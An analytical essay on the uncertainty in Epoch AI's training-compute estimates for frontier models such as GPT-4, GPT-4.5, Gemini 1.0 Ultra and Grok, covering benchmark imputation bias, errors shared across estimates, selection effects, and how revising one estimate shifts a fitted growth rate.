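For a few models, performance can only be used to judge whether training compute passed a threshold. Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 with Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP. Sora and Veo 2 produced better results and their developers had plenty of chips, so Epoch judged that both had probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP. Such models can't be included in a trend fit because they have no numerical compute estimate.

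### Testing the method on known models

Epoch checked the method with a leave-one-out test. It removed a model with known compute from the reference set, refitted the curves to the others, estimated the missing model's compute from its scores, and compared the result with the true figure. It also removed the whole Llama 3 family at once, which gave three more estimates.

| Model removed | True compute (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ true |
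|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (family removed) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (family removed) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 405B (family removed) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |

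Epoch AI reports an average error of a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The average is the arithmetic mean of the seven errors, where an estimate of half the true value counts as a factor of two. Their geometric mean, which is more natural for a trend on a logarithmic scale, is 2.0.

Five of the seven estimates are too high. The largest error is for DeepSeek-V2, a 2024 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Epoch overestimated its training compute 4.6-fold, as one would expect if DeepSeek had trained it unusually efficiently. The estimates average 1.4 times the true values (geometric mean), but seven estimates are too few to establish an upward bias. If each were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least five would be too high nearly a quarter of the time. The seven estimates are also not independent, because they cover only six models and three come from the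 same refit.

Epoch estimated the training compute of Llama 3 405B twice from the same benchmark scores. The estimate was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the reference set included smaller models from the same family, and 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP when it did not. Removing those models therefore raised the estimate by a factor of 1.8.

The test may also overstate the method's accuracy. It needs models with known compute, so all six have open weights, but the method is mainly used for closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If those companies have better training methods than everyone else, the curves will overestimate their compute, and a test on open models won't reveal the error. None of the six models used more than 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the test gives no direct evidence about models trained with more compute.

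### How the error grows with release date

A constant upward bias of 1.4x would do limited harm to a growth trend, because it would raise all the imputed points by the same factor and leave the slope between them unchanged. A bias that grew over time would do more harm.

Let E be a model's training efficiency compared with the reference set, so that a model with E = 2 scores as well as a reference model that used twice the compute. Then

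imputed compute = E × true compute

If training methods improve by a factor of g each year and the reference curve stays fixed, E also grows by a factor of g each year. On a logarithmic plot, the slope of the imputed values is then the true slope plus log₁₀ g, so the estimated growth rate is too high.

Ho and colleagues estimated g by putting 179 models on a single capability scale and measuring how the compute needed to reach a given capability fell over time. Their central estimate is a factor of about 6 a year. The range is very wide, from 1 (no improvement) to 50, mainly because they had only three families of Llama models for estimating how capability rises with compute alone. The blogger tmychow assumes a factor of 4 a year in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*.

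Suppose a developer trains every new model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its first model is as efficient as the models in the reference set.

| Time since the reference set | True compute (FLOP) | Imputed, efficiency rising 4x a year | Imputed, efficiency rising 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 months | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 12 months | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 8.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
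| 24 months | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 7.2 × 10²⁶ |

The imputed series shows compute growing 4x or 6x a year, about as fast as the published frontier trend, even though actual compute has not grown at all. An analyst who relied on the series would miss that scaling had stopped.

The real estimates have not climbed this steeply, but the same problem may affect them. Epoch AI imputed 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4o (May 2024), a rise of 1.7x in half a year, or 3x a year. An efficiency gain of 3x a year, half the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, could produce the whole increase even if compute had not changed. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch gave GPT-4o a range of 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The geometric midpoint of that range is 2.2 × 10²⁵, the same as the imputed figure for GPT-4 Turbo.

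One remedy is to keep refitting the curves to recent models, but few recent models of similar size have known compute. Another is to estimate the effect of time and subtract it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) fits a model's error rate to its training compute, with separate terms for the publication date and the developer. A similar fit could correct an imputed compute value for the average yearly gain in efficiency. Correcting for a particular company's methods would also require that company to have disclosed the compute of at least some comparable models.

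Epoch recognises the bias. It gave no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model came out later than the models whose compute it had imputed, so algorithmic progress would have made the estimate too high. But Epoch does list an imputed value for GPT-4.5, which came out in the same month as Gemini 2.0 Pro, February 2025.

### GPT-4.5: two methods, two answers

The imputed value for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This should be an overestimate by the reasoning Epoch applied to Gemini 2.0 Pro, but the hardware evidence suggests it is an underestimate.

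For its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The low and high figures are the 10th and 90th percentiles. They rest on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, an outside estimate, and a run that probably lasted from May to September 2024. Epoch did not convert these figures into FLOP, but the hardware formula can. With a 16-bit peak of 990 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip and a utilisation of 35%, the low ends give

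40,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.35 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

and the high ends give

100,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.35 × 165 × 86,400 ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The geometric midpoint of this range is 2.3 × 10²⁶, 3.6 times the imputed value. The ends of the range are also a little extreme, because they combine the low estimates of chip count and running time or the high estimates of both. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, an 80% range at the same 35% utilisation is closer to 1.3–4.0 × 10²⁶.

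OpenAI's public remarks fit the higher figure better. In a discussion of the training run quoted in Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the team was aiming for "another 10x jump". A colleague explained that each whole number in the GPT series stood for a 100-fold increase, so half a step is tenfold. Ten times Epoch's figure for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁶. This is only moderate support, because any error in the GPT-4 estimate carries over, and the speakers may have been counting efficiency gains as well as raw compute.

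Low utilisation could narrow the gap. The run was too big for one cluster, so OpenAI had to spread it over several, and early on it ran far slower than planned. But utilisation is usually 30–50%, and to bring the total down to 6.4 × 10²⁵ it would have to be 21% even with the fewest chips and the shortest run, and about 10% in the middle of both ranges. OpenAI may also have used only part of the Arizona site, or used it for less time than Epoch assumes. But training in 8-bit arithmetic would widen the gap, because the same chips could do more operations.

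Random error in the imputation could also explain the factor of 3.6, which lies within Epoch's 90% interval (up to 5.0). However, the large errors in the leave-one-out test were all overestimates, and the worst underestimate was by a factor of 2.1. GPT-4.5 is also larger than any model in that test. By 2025, scores on many of the older benchmarks were close to the maximum, where a slightly lower score greatly reduces the compute estimate.

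The choice of reference models probably explains more. tmychow fitted curves to the Llama 3 models alone, assumed that GPT-4.5 had used ten times GPT-4's compute (2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on his figures), and found that its scores were on or above the curves. A similar calculation is possible with the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. In their three Llama families, capability rises by an average of 0.168 when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The difference of 0.49 between the two models is then worth

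e^(0.49 / 0.168) ≈ 18.5

times as much compute at GPT-4's level of efficiency, or 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is rough. Using the steepest or the shallowest of the three families instead of the average gives anything from 12 to 59 times.

The more efficient the reference models, the less training compute GPT-4.5 appears to have used. The estimate is about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP when GPT-4.5 is compared with GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, and at least 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP when it is compared with Llama 3, from 2024. It falls to 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with Epoch's reference set, which includes only models at least as efficient as Llama 3. We cannot tell from the scores alone which comparison is right.

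If the hardware estimate is about right, GPT-4.5 was three or four times less efficient than Epoch's reference models, at least on these benchmarks. Other evidence supports this. Two former OpenAI employees told Fortune (2025) that the company had meant the model to be GPT-5 but never got the broad improvement it wanted. In the discussion that Lockwood quotes, an OpenAI speaker said that good training text, rather than compute, had begun to limit some of the work. When text runs short, extra compute improves scores by less than the curve predicts.

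Some of the reference models may also have been distilled, meaning they were trained on the output of larger models. Developers often train smaller models this way, which raises their scores without adding to their own training compute. Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their estimate of efficiency for this reason. Any that remain in a reference set make the curve underestimate the compute used by a model trained mostly from scratch.

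The hardware estimate looks like the better of the two. Epoch AI writes that it has more evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and running time than about its FLOP, and elsewhere on its list of the largest models it groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 as "next-generation" in scale. That grouping would make little sense if GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a seventh of Epoch AI's figure for Grok-3. The true value seems most likely to be between 1 × 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

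The choice greatly changes OpenAI's apparent compute growth rate. GPT-4.5 came out just under two years after GPT-4. With the imputed value, compute tripled between the two models, or 1.8x a year. With 2.3 × 10²⁶, it grew elevenfold, or 3.4x a year.

Evidence that doesn't rely on benchmarks or satellite images would be valuable. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates the size of closed models from how accurately they reproduce well-known texts, since larger models memorise more. The method gave reliable lower bounds for open models of known size. But it estimates only the number of parameters, so using the counting formula would still require an estimate of the amount of training text.

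### Gemini 1.0 Ultra: a blended estimate

Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023. Google named the type of chip used to train the model, but not the number of chips or how long training took. Epoch AI lists its training compute as 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure that combines an estimate inferred from benchmark scores with one based on hardware.

The hardware-based estimate is itself uncertain. Google trained the model on TPUv4 chips, which peak at 275 × 10¹² FLOP/s. SemiAnalysis suggested the run could have used about 57,000 of them, and a press report gave a figure of 77,000 for the whole Gemini effort. At 40% utilisation, these numbers of chips would perform 1.6 × 10²⁵ and 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month. Three months on the smaller number would total 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six months on the larger would total 1.3 × 10²⁶.

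Epoch's central hardware estimate was reportedly about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An outsider who checked the calculation noticed that the text gave a running time of three to six months, while the code allowed one to six. Raising the minimum to three months increases the central estimate to about 10²⁶ FLOP. The figure that blends the hardware estimate with benchmark scores is lower than both of these, so the benchmark scores must have lowered it.

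Other outside estimates are higher too. SemiAnalysis placed the model at about 7 × 10²⁵ on a chart in June 2024, and online estimates have ranged from 8 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. These estimates rely on much of the same evidence about chips, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. But they show that Epoch's figure could easily be too low by a factor of 1.4 to 2. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its data to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025. If the highest of the outside estimates is right, Google reached about that level 14 months earlier.

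Blending two estimates is reasonable when both methods are weak and make different mistakes, since their errors partly cancel. But the database then contains a single number that mixes the errors of both methods. If Epoch later improved its reference curves, it would also need to revise the figure for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, by an amount that depends on how much weight the benchmarks had.

### Why imputed values cannot show how scores depend on compute

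An imputed value is the compute at which the reference curve gives the model's score. With a single benchmark, the model therefore lies exactly on the curve, whatever its true compute, and with a median over many benchmarks it lies close to most of the curves. Adding such models to a plot of scores against compute makes the sample look larger and the fit tighter, but it provides no new evidence about scaling because the imputation makes the points fit the existing relationship.

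Imputed compute would cause more serious errors in studies of efficiency. Suppose a developer doubles its training efficiency and trains a new model with the same compute as the last one. The new model scores higher, and imputation attributes the gain to a doubling of compute, so the developer's efficiency appears unchanged in the data. A study that included many such values would underestimate how fast training methods improve, and analysts might then use that low rate to argue that the bias in imputed compute is small.

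Epoch AI warns users of its database to exclude imputed values from any analysis of benchmarks and compute, and records the estimation method for each model to make this possible. Such analyses should also exclude blended values, such as the one for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, because they are partly based on benchmark scores.

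## How large the errors are and which of them are shared

Epoch AI assigns confidence classes to the records in its database. Nine times out of ten, the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of a Confident figure, 10 of a Likely figure, and 31 of a Speculative figure, in either direction.

Trend fits use logarithms, so it helps to convert each class into a standard deviation, σ (sigma), of the error in log₁₀ C. If these errors follow a normal distribution, 90% of them lie within 1.645 standard deviations of zero. A class that allows a factor of f either way therefore has

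σ = log₁₀ f / 1.645

| Class | 90% interval | σ (orders of magnitude) | σ as a factor | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x either way | 0.29 | about 2x | Developer's own figures, or only utilisation assumed |
| Likely | 10x either way | 0.61 | about 4x | An important detail missing, such as the number format |
| Speculative | 31x either way | 0.91 | about 8x | Plausible ranges for unreported chips and running time |

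A factor of 8 is large even for this field. Compute growing 5x a year takes nearly 16 months to increase that much.

The classes are only a rough guide to the error in compute. Each one reflects whichever of a model's training compute, parameter count and dataset size is most uncertain. A model with well-documented compute can therefore be labelled Speculative because outsiders know little about its training text. The definition has also changed. Epoch AI's *Changelog* dates the 90% intervals to June 2024, more than a year after GPT-4 came out, and lists no review of earlier labels.

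### GPT-4's label and its interval

Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as the example of a Speculative estimate in its documentation, because secondhand reports allow only a rough guess at the hardware and running time. On its list of the largest models, Epoch labels the same estimate "Low-precision", which belongs to a different scale. Mistral Large is also "Low-precision" on that list, but it is rated Likely and GPT-4 Speculative in *Compute-intensive models*, a public table from Epoch's database with entries up to February 2025.

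The "high-precision" label on that list can be misleading. It covers Doubao-pro, a closed model from the Chinese company ByteDance, whose compute estimate *Compute-intensive models* rates as Speculative. Epoch got 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by multiplying 500 billion parameters by 8.35 trillion tokens and by 6. The parameter count comes from an online post that mentioned models of both 500 and 800 billion parameters. The token count comes from a claim that ByteDance had used about a tenth of roughly 500 terabytes of data. With 800 billion parameters, the same calculation gives 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

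Epoch also recorded a 90% interval for the GPT-4 compute estimate itself. This interval is far narrower than the range for the Speculative class and far wider than the range from the leaked figures.

| Range for GPT-4 | Training compute (FLOP) | σ, if read as a 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low and high ends of the leaked figures | 1.9–2.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.03 |
| Epoch's interval for this estimate | 0.8–4.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.22 |
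| Speculative class | 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ | 0.91 |

The Speculative range for GPT-4 is too wide to take literally. Its lower end is barely twice the compute of GPT-3, and its upper end would have taken 25,000 A100s more than six years at 40% utilisation. Epoch's own interval is more sensible for a trend fit, but its σ of 0.22 is smaller than that of a typical Confident model, which seems too low for an estimate that goes back to one leak.

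GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, shows the same mismatch. Epoch also classes its compute estimate as Speculative, but gives an interval of 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is less than a factor of 3 either way. DataHub's *API Access*, which describes a March 2026 copy of Epoch's data, lists separate fields for the lower and upper bounds on a model's compute. Where Epoch has filled them in, those bounds are better to use than the class.

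### What a range leaves out

The leaked figures give a narrow range for GPT-4 because only two inputs vary, running time and utilisation, and both of their ranges come from the leak. The range accounts for imprecision in those two inputs, but not for the possibility that the leak is false or that the analyst made a wrong assumption about how the developer trained the model.

Imprecise inputs are the easiest to deal with. The hardware formula multiplies its inputs, so on a logarithmic scale their errors add. If the errors are independent, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add too:

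σ_C² = σ_H² + σ_P² + σ_u²

Here H is the number of chip-hours, P is peak speed and u is utilisation. If an analyst knows the chip and its number format, and knows the chip-hours to within a factor of 3, then σ_H = 0.29. Reading 30–50% as a 90% interval for utilisation gives σ_u = 0.07. The combined σ is 0.30, or a factor of 3.1 either way. Uncertainty about utilisation adds little here because the error in chip-hours is much larger.

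When an estimate has more inputs, it is easier to simulate the error. Cottier and colleagues did this for training cost, not for compute. They repeatedly drew a random value for each input from a set range and calculated the resulting cost. For models trained on GPUs, the 90% interval for the run's hardware and energy cost was 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate. For models trained on Google's TPUs, whose prices are less certain, it was 0.2 to 5 times. The results were most sensitive to the price of a chip and to the chip-hours, which they assumed to be accurate within a factor of 3.

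Cottier and colleagues also checked their amortised method against OPT-175B, an open model from Meta whose developers reported spending $1.98 million. The method gave $700,000, so the reported cost was 2.8 times the estimate, just inside the simulated interval. For some models, they worked out the chip-hours from an estimate of training compute. An error in that estimate would carry over into the cost, so the cost trend is not fully independent evidence for the compute trend.

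A simulation like this starts from the analyst's sources, so it gives the same reassuring answer whether those sources are right or wrong. The possibility of a false source has to go in separately. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the leak about GPT-4 is right and only utilisation is uncertain (σ = 0.07), and a 10% chance that it is badly wrong, with an error as large as in the Likely class (σ = 0.61). The overall standard deviation is

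√(0.9 × 0.07² + 0.1 × 0.61²) ≈ 0.20

This is close to the 0.22 implied by Epoch's interval. With these illustrative probabilities, nearly 90% of the variance comes from the one-in-ten chance that the leak is wrong. Better information about utilisation would barely reduce the variance. A second, independent source for the number of chips would help far more.

The effect of wrong assumptions about training is harder to quantify. For example, Saudi Aramco announced a model called Metabrain in March 2024, and a press report gave it 250 billion parameters and "seven trillion data points" from more than 90 years of company history. *Compute-intensive models* lists its training compute as 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, calculated from the counting formula with each data point treated as one token. That calculation would not apply if many of the data points were instrument readings, or if Aramco had adapted an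 existing model instead of training one from scratch. Using wider ranges for the parameter and data counts would not correct either error.

Some error remains even when the developer discloses a lot. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, Meta published the parameter count, the amount of training text and the chip-hours. The counting formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The hardware formula gives 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the 40% utilisation that Epoch assumed, which is 1.6 times as much. Epoch entered the geometric mean of the two. The methods would agree only if utilisation had been about 25%, well below the 38–43% that Meta reported for the larger model in the family. The chip-hours may include work other than the main training run.

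### Estimates tied to GPT-4

An error in one estimate can spread to others that rely on it. GPT-4 matters most here because developers of rival models often compared their models with it. The table below uses Epoch's records to show what should follow if GPT-4 had used 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twice the published figure and just inside Epoch's interval.

| Model | Recorded compute (FLOP) | Link to GPT-4 | Consistent value if GPT-4's figure doubled |
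|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2.5 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Developer claims 40% of GPT-4's compute | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Compute "similar" to GPT-4's | About 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | xAI says it used more than GPT-4 | Above 4.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok-1.5 | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | Geometric mean of Grok-1 and Grok-2 | Above 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

Epoch AI's compute estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus comes from benchmark scores. Doubling the estimate for GPT-4 would not automatically change that figure, but it would make two of Epoch's claims inconsistent. Epoch's reasoning about Anthropic's later models also starts from GPT-4. It reasoned that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably used a similar amount of compute to GPT-4, that Claude Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that Claude Opus 4 is larger still, at about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

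Revising GPT-4's figure downward would affect the neighbouring estimates less. If the figure halved, 40% of the new figure would be even further below the 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch treats as a minimum for Inflection-2.5, so Epoch would presumably leave that estimate unchanged. xAI's statement about Grok-2 would also still hold.

An error in the estimate for GPT-4 does not always carry over to a model whose compute is stated as a share of GPT-4's. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024) does not explain how it arrived at its figure of 40%. If Inflection divided its own known compute by the leaked total for GPT-4, multiplying 40% by that total recovers Inflection's true compute, even if the leak is wrong. Revising the GPT-4 estimate would then introduce an error into a correct figure. If Inflection had inside knowledge of GPT-4's compute, the revision should carry over in full.

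### Shared assumptions and averaging

Estimates can also share an error even if none was derived from another. If analysts assume 40% utilisation for a group of models whose developers actually achieved 35%, every one of those estimates is 14% too high. Epoch varies its assumption by model. In *Compute-intensive models*, it assumes 30% for Mistral Large and 50% for Reka Core, a closed model from Reka AI. This avoids a single shared error but can create false differences between models. Llama 3.3 has the same number of parameters as Llama 3.1 70B, and Epoch's records use the same 15 trillion tokens and 7 million chip-hours for both. Yet the compute estimate for Llama 3.1 70B is 16% higher, because Epoch assumed 40% utilisation for one and 30% for the other.

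Errors are more strongly correlated under benchmark imputation, since an error in the reference curves affects every estimate based on them. The correlation is strongest between a base model and the models derived from it. The database lists AI Singapore's SEA-LION V3 at 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 99% of which is Meta's training of Llama 3.1 70B, so any error in the Llama estimate is repeated in the SEA-LION estimate. Cottier and colleagues left fine-tuned versions out of their dataset to avoid counting the same run twice.

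Averaging many estimates reduces independent errors but not shared ones. Suppose that each of n estimates has an independent error with standard deviation σᵢ, and that all of them also have a common error with standard deviation σₛ. The standard deviation of their average is

√(σₛ² + σᵢ²/n)

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first stays the same. The next table uses σᵢ = 0.29, the value for the Confident class, and compares σₛ = 0 (no shared error) with σₛ = 0.15. A σₛ of 0.15 corresponds to a factor of 1.4, about the average overestimate in Epoch's test of benchmark imputation.

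| Number of estimates | Error in the average, no shared error | Error in the average, σₛ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95x | 2.12x |
| 10 | 1.24x | 1.50x |
| 100 | 1.07x | 1.42x |

With the shared error, ten estimates give only about as much information as three and a half independent ones, and increasing the number to a hundred adds little. The level of a fitted line is a kind of average, so the same is true of it. More closed models would make the line look better supported, but much of the extra support would be illusory if Epoch estimated them all in the same way.

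### Choosing the largest models by estimated compute

Analysts have to pick frontier models by estimated compute, and an overestimated model is more likely to make the list than an underestimated one.

Suppose that 40 models used half the compute needed to qualify, and 10 used twice as much as needed. This split is reasonable because there are generally more models just below a high cut-off than above it. With errors of σ = 0.29, about 15% of each group ends up on the wrong side, so six of the smaller models get onto the list and one or two of the larger ones drop off. Around 40% of the models on the list don't belong there, and their estimates are all at least twice the true value. With errors as large as in the Likely class, the share rises to nearly two thirds.

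Aramco's Metabrain may be a real case. On the figures in *Compute-intensive models*, it was the eighth-largest model in the world when Aramco announced it, just ahead of Inflection-2. If its true compute was a tenth of Epoch's figure, which is at the edge of the Likely interval, the model was well outside the top ten.

Close to the cut-off, whether a model counts as frontier depends on differences much smaller than the errors in the compute estimates. When xAI announced Grok-1.5 in March 2024, it ranked eleventh on the same figures, 7% behind Inflection-2.5, and so missed the top ten. It would have ranked tenth if Epoch AI had accepted Inflection's statement that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's training compute, or 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's current top-five rule has the same problem at a different cut-off.

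Cottier and colleagues preferred the top-ten rule to rules based on a model's distance from the overall trend or its percentile, because it is less sensitive to which smaller models happen to be in the database. They also found that the exact cut-off makes little difference to the growth rate of cost, as with compute. Both are good reasons for the rule, but the bias remains because every version of the rule ranks models by the same uncertain estimates.

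The bias probably affects trends as well as levels. When most leading developers published their compute, few models could be listed by mistake. As more of the largest models became closed, the estimates became less certain and left more room for overestimates, which would make growth look faster than it was. A large model with no compute estimate, by contrast, cannot be listed at all.

### Changes in what counts as training compute

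A compute series can also shift because the figures start to include or leave out part of the training. The clearest recent case is post-training, the stages after the main pre-training run. It now includes large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it to make successful answers more likely.

According to Epoch AI, most language models until about September 2024 used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so leaving out post-training lowered the total by about 1%. Epoch cites one estimate that post-training compute for reasoning models could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, if pre-training compute stayed constant, post-training compute would rise from 1% of it to 10% after four months and 100% after eight. A series that counted only pre-training would then miss half of the total. Epoch did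 not expect such growth to last much more than a year.

The hardware formula counts whatever the chips were doing during the period the analyst chose, which may include reinforcement learning. The counting formula covers only the tokens the analyst puts into it, normally the pre-training tokens. If two developers trained identical models, each using as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, an analyst who used a different formula for each could get estimates a factor of two apart.

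The database rules also leave room for interpretation. Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately and defines it partly as the clear use of a pre-trained model in a distinct phase of training. Reinforcement learning after pre-training seems to qualify. DataHub's copy of the data lists an additional field for post-training compute. Anyone comparing recent models with older ones has to check whether the main figure already includes post-training compute, because including it for only some models would change the trend.

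Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written, raises a more difficult question. Epoch AI asks whether the compute of a small model should include the compute used to train the larger model that wrote its text. The answer can matter a great deal. Suppose that a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B writes a trillion tokens for a model the size of Llama 3.1 70B. Writing needs only the forward pass, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token:

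2 × 405 × 10⁹ × 10¹² ≈ 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP

Including the compute the larger model used to generate training text adds 13% to the small model's 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the larger model makes the total about seven times the original figure. The larger model may have generated text for many other models, though, and adding its whole training run to each model's total would count the same compute repeatedly. DataHub has a separate field for the smaller addition, the compute used to generate the text. Keeping it separate seems best for estimating a trend, since this keeps the figures comparable with those for older models and still lets an analyst test how much the growth rate depends on including it.

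## How one revised estimate changes a growth rate or an apparent break

Epoch AI has already revised some of its estimates. Its table of notable models up to September 2025 lists GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than three times the benchmark-based figure on its mid-2025 list. The same table lists Grok-3 at 3.5 × 10²⁶, down from 4.6 × 10²⁶. How much such a revision changes a fitted growth rate depends on the model's release date, how many other models are in the fit and, most of all, whether other estimates contain the same error.

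### Revising one point on a straight line

The least-squares slope is

b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)·yᵢ / S, where S = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Here tᵢ is the release date of model i in years, t̄ is the average date, and yᵢ is log₁₀ of the model's compute. Suppose an analyst revises the estimate for model k, so that y_k changes by Δy. The other terms in the sum stay the same, so the slope changes by

Δb = (t_k − t̄) × Δy / S

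and the growth factor changes by a factor of 10^Δb.

In this formula, the change in slope depends only on the size of the revision, the model's release date and the spread of all the release dates, regardless of how far the model is from the line. If a model was released exactly on the average date, revising its estimate by any amount leaves the slope unchanged. Raising the estimate only shifts the whole line up slightly. The effects of several revisions add up, so the effect of a shared error is easy to calculate.

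This example uses five record or near-record models: GPT-3 (May 2020), GPT-4 (March 2023), Gemini 1.0 Ultra (December 2023), Grok-3 (February 2025) and Grok 4 (July 2025). With the older figure for Grok-3, a straight line fitted to them has a slope of 0.647, or growth of 4.4x a year. Their average date is late August 2023, and S is 16.5.

Tripling an estimate adds 0.477 to its logarithm. Grok 4 came out 1.88 years after the average date, so tripling its estimate changes the slope by

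1.88 × 0.477 / 16.5 ≈ 0.054

This multiplies the growth factor by 1.13, raising it to 5.0x a year. The table gives the same calculation for each model, changing one estimate at a time.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Years from average date | Growth if estimate tripled | Growth if estimate cut to a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.0 × 10²³ | −3.23 | 3.6x | 5.5x |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | −0.44 | 4.3x | 4.6x |
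| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | +0.29 | 4.5x | 4.3x |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | +1.49 | 4.9x | 4.0x |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | +1.88 | 5.0x | 3.9x |

GPT-4 has the most disputed estimate of the five, but revising it would hardly change the growth rate because GPT-4 came out only five months before the average release date. GPT-3 has by far the most leverage, but OpenAI published enough about it to calculate its compute. Grok 4 has the next most leverage, and its estimate is much weaker.

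An error in the estimate for Grok 4 would also be hard to see on the plot, because a point with high leverage pulls the fitted line toward itself. Tripling the estimate for Grok 4 and refitting the line would leave the model only a factor of 1.5 above it, compared with 2.6 for GPT-4 after the same change. An analyst looking for outliers would therefore notice the error in GPT-4, which barely changes the slope, but could easily miss the one in Grok 4.

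The two Grok estimates are not independent either. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train, based on what it knew about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up training since. Epoch AI describes xAI's public statements as often vague. If both estimates were twice the true values, correcting both would lower the example's growth rate from 4.4x to 3.8x a year, while correcting only the Grok 4 estimate would lower it to 4.1x.

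Epoch's actual revision of Grok-3, from 4.6 × 10²⁶ to 3.5 × 10²⁶, has a smaller effect. It gives growth of 4.3x a year, because Epoch's published figure for Grok 4 is still about 5 × 10²⁶. If Epoch had lowered its Grok 4 estimate in the same proportion, the rate would be 4.2x.

### Random errors and errors related to date

Errors in compute lie on the vertical axis of the plot. If eᵢ is the error in the logarithm of model i's compute, the resulting error in the slope is

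Σ(tᵢ − t̄)·eᵢ / S

If the errors are unrelated to release date, this sum is zero on average, because overestimates of late models, which make the line too steep, are as likely as overestimates of early models, which make it too flat. Such errors therefore don't bias the slope, but they make it noisier. If the errors are also independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of the slope is σ/√S. For the five models, with σ = 0.29 (the value for Epoch's Confident class), the 90% range is 3.4x to 5.8x a year around the central estimate of 4.4x.

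Random errors on the horizontal axis bias the estimated growth rate downward by flattening the fitted line. This is a minor concern here because release dates are public, but a release date is an imperfect guide to when a developer trained the model. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after finishing its training, while xAI released Grok-3 about six weeks after finishing the main part of its training. These delays differ by about five and a half months, in which compute roughly doubles at a growth rate of 4.4x a year. Dating both models by the end of training would therefore change their relative positions about as much as doubling the compute estimate for GPT-4.

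Errors in compute estimates bias the slope when they are correlated with the date, and adding more models does not remove the bias. For example, imputing compute from benchmark scores can cause the estimates to drift upward over time.

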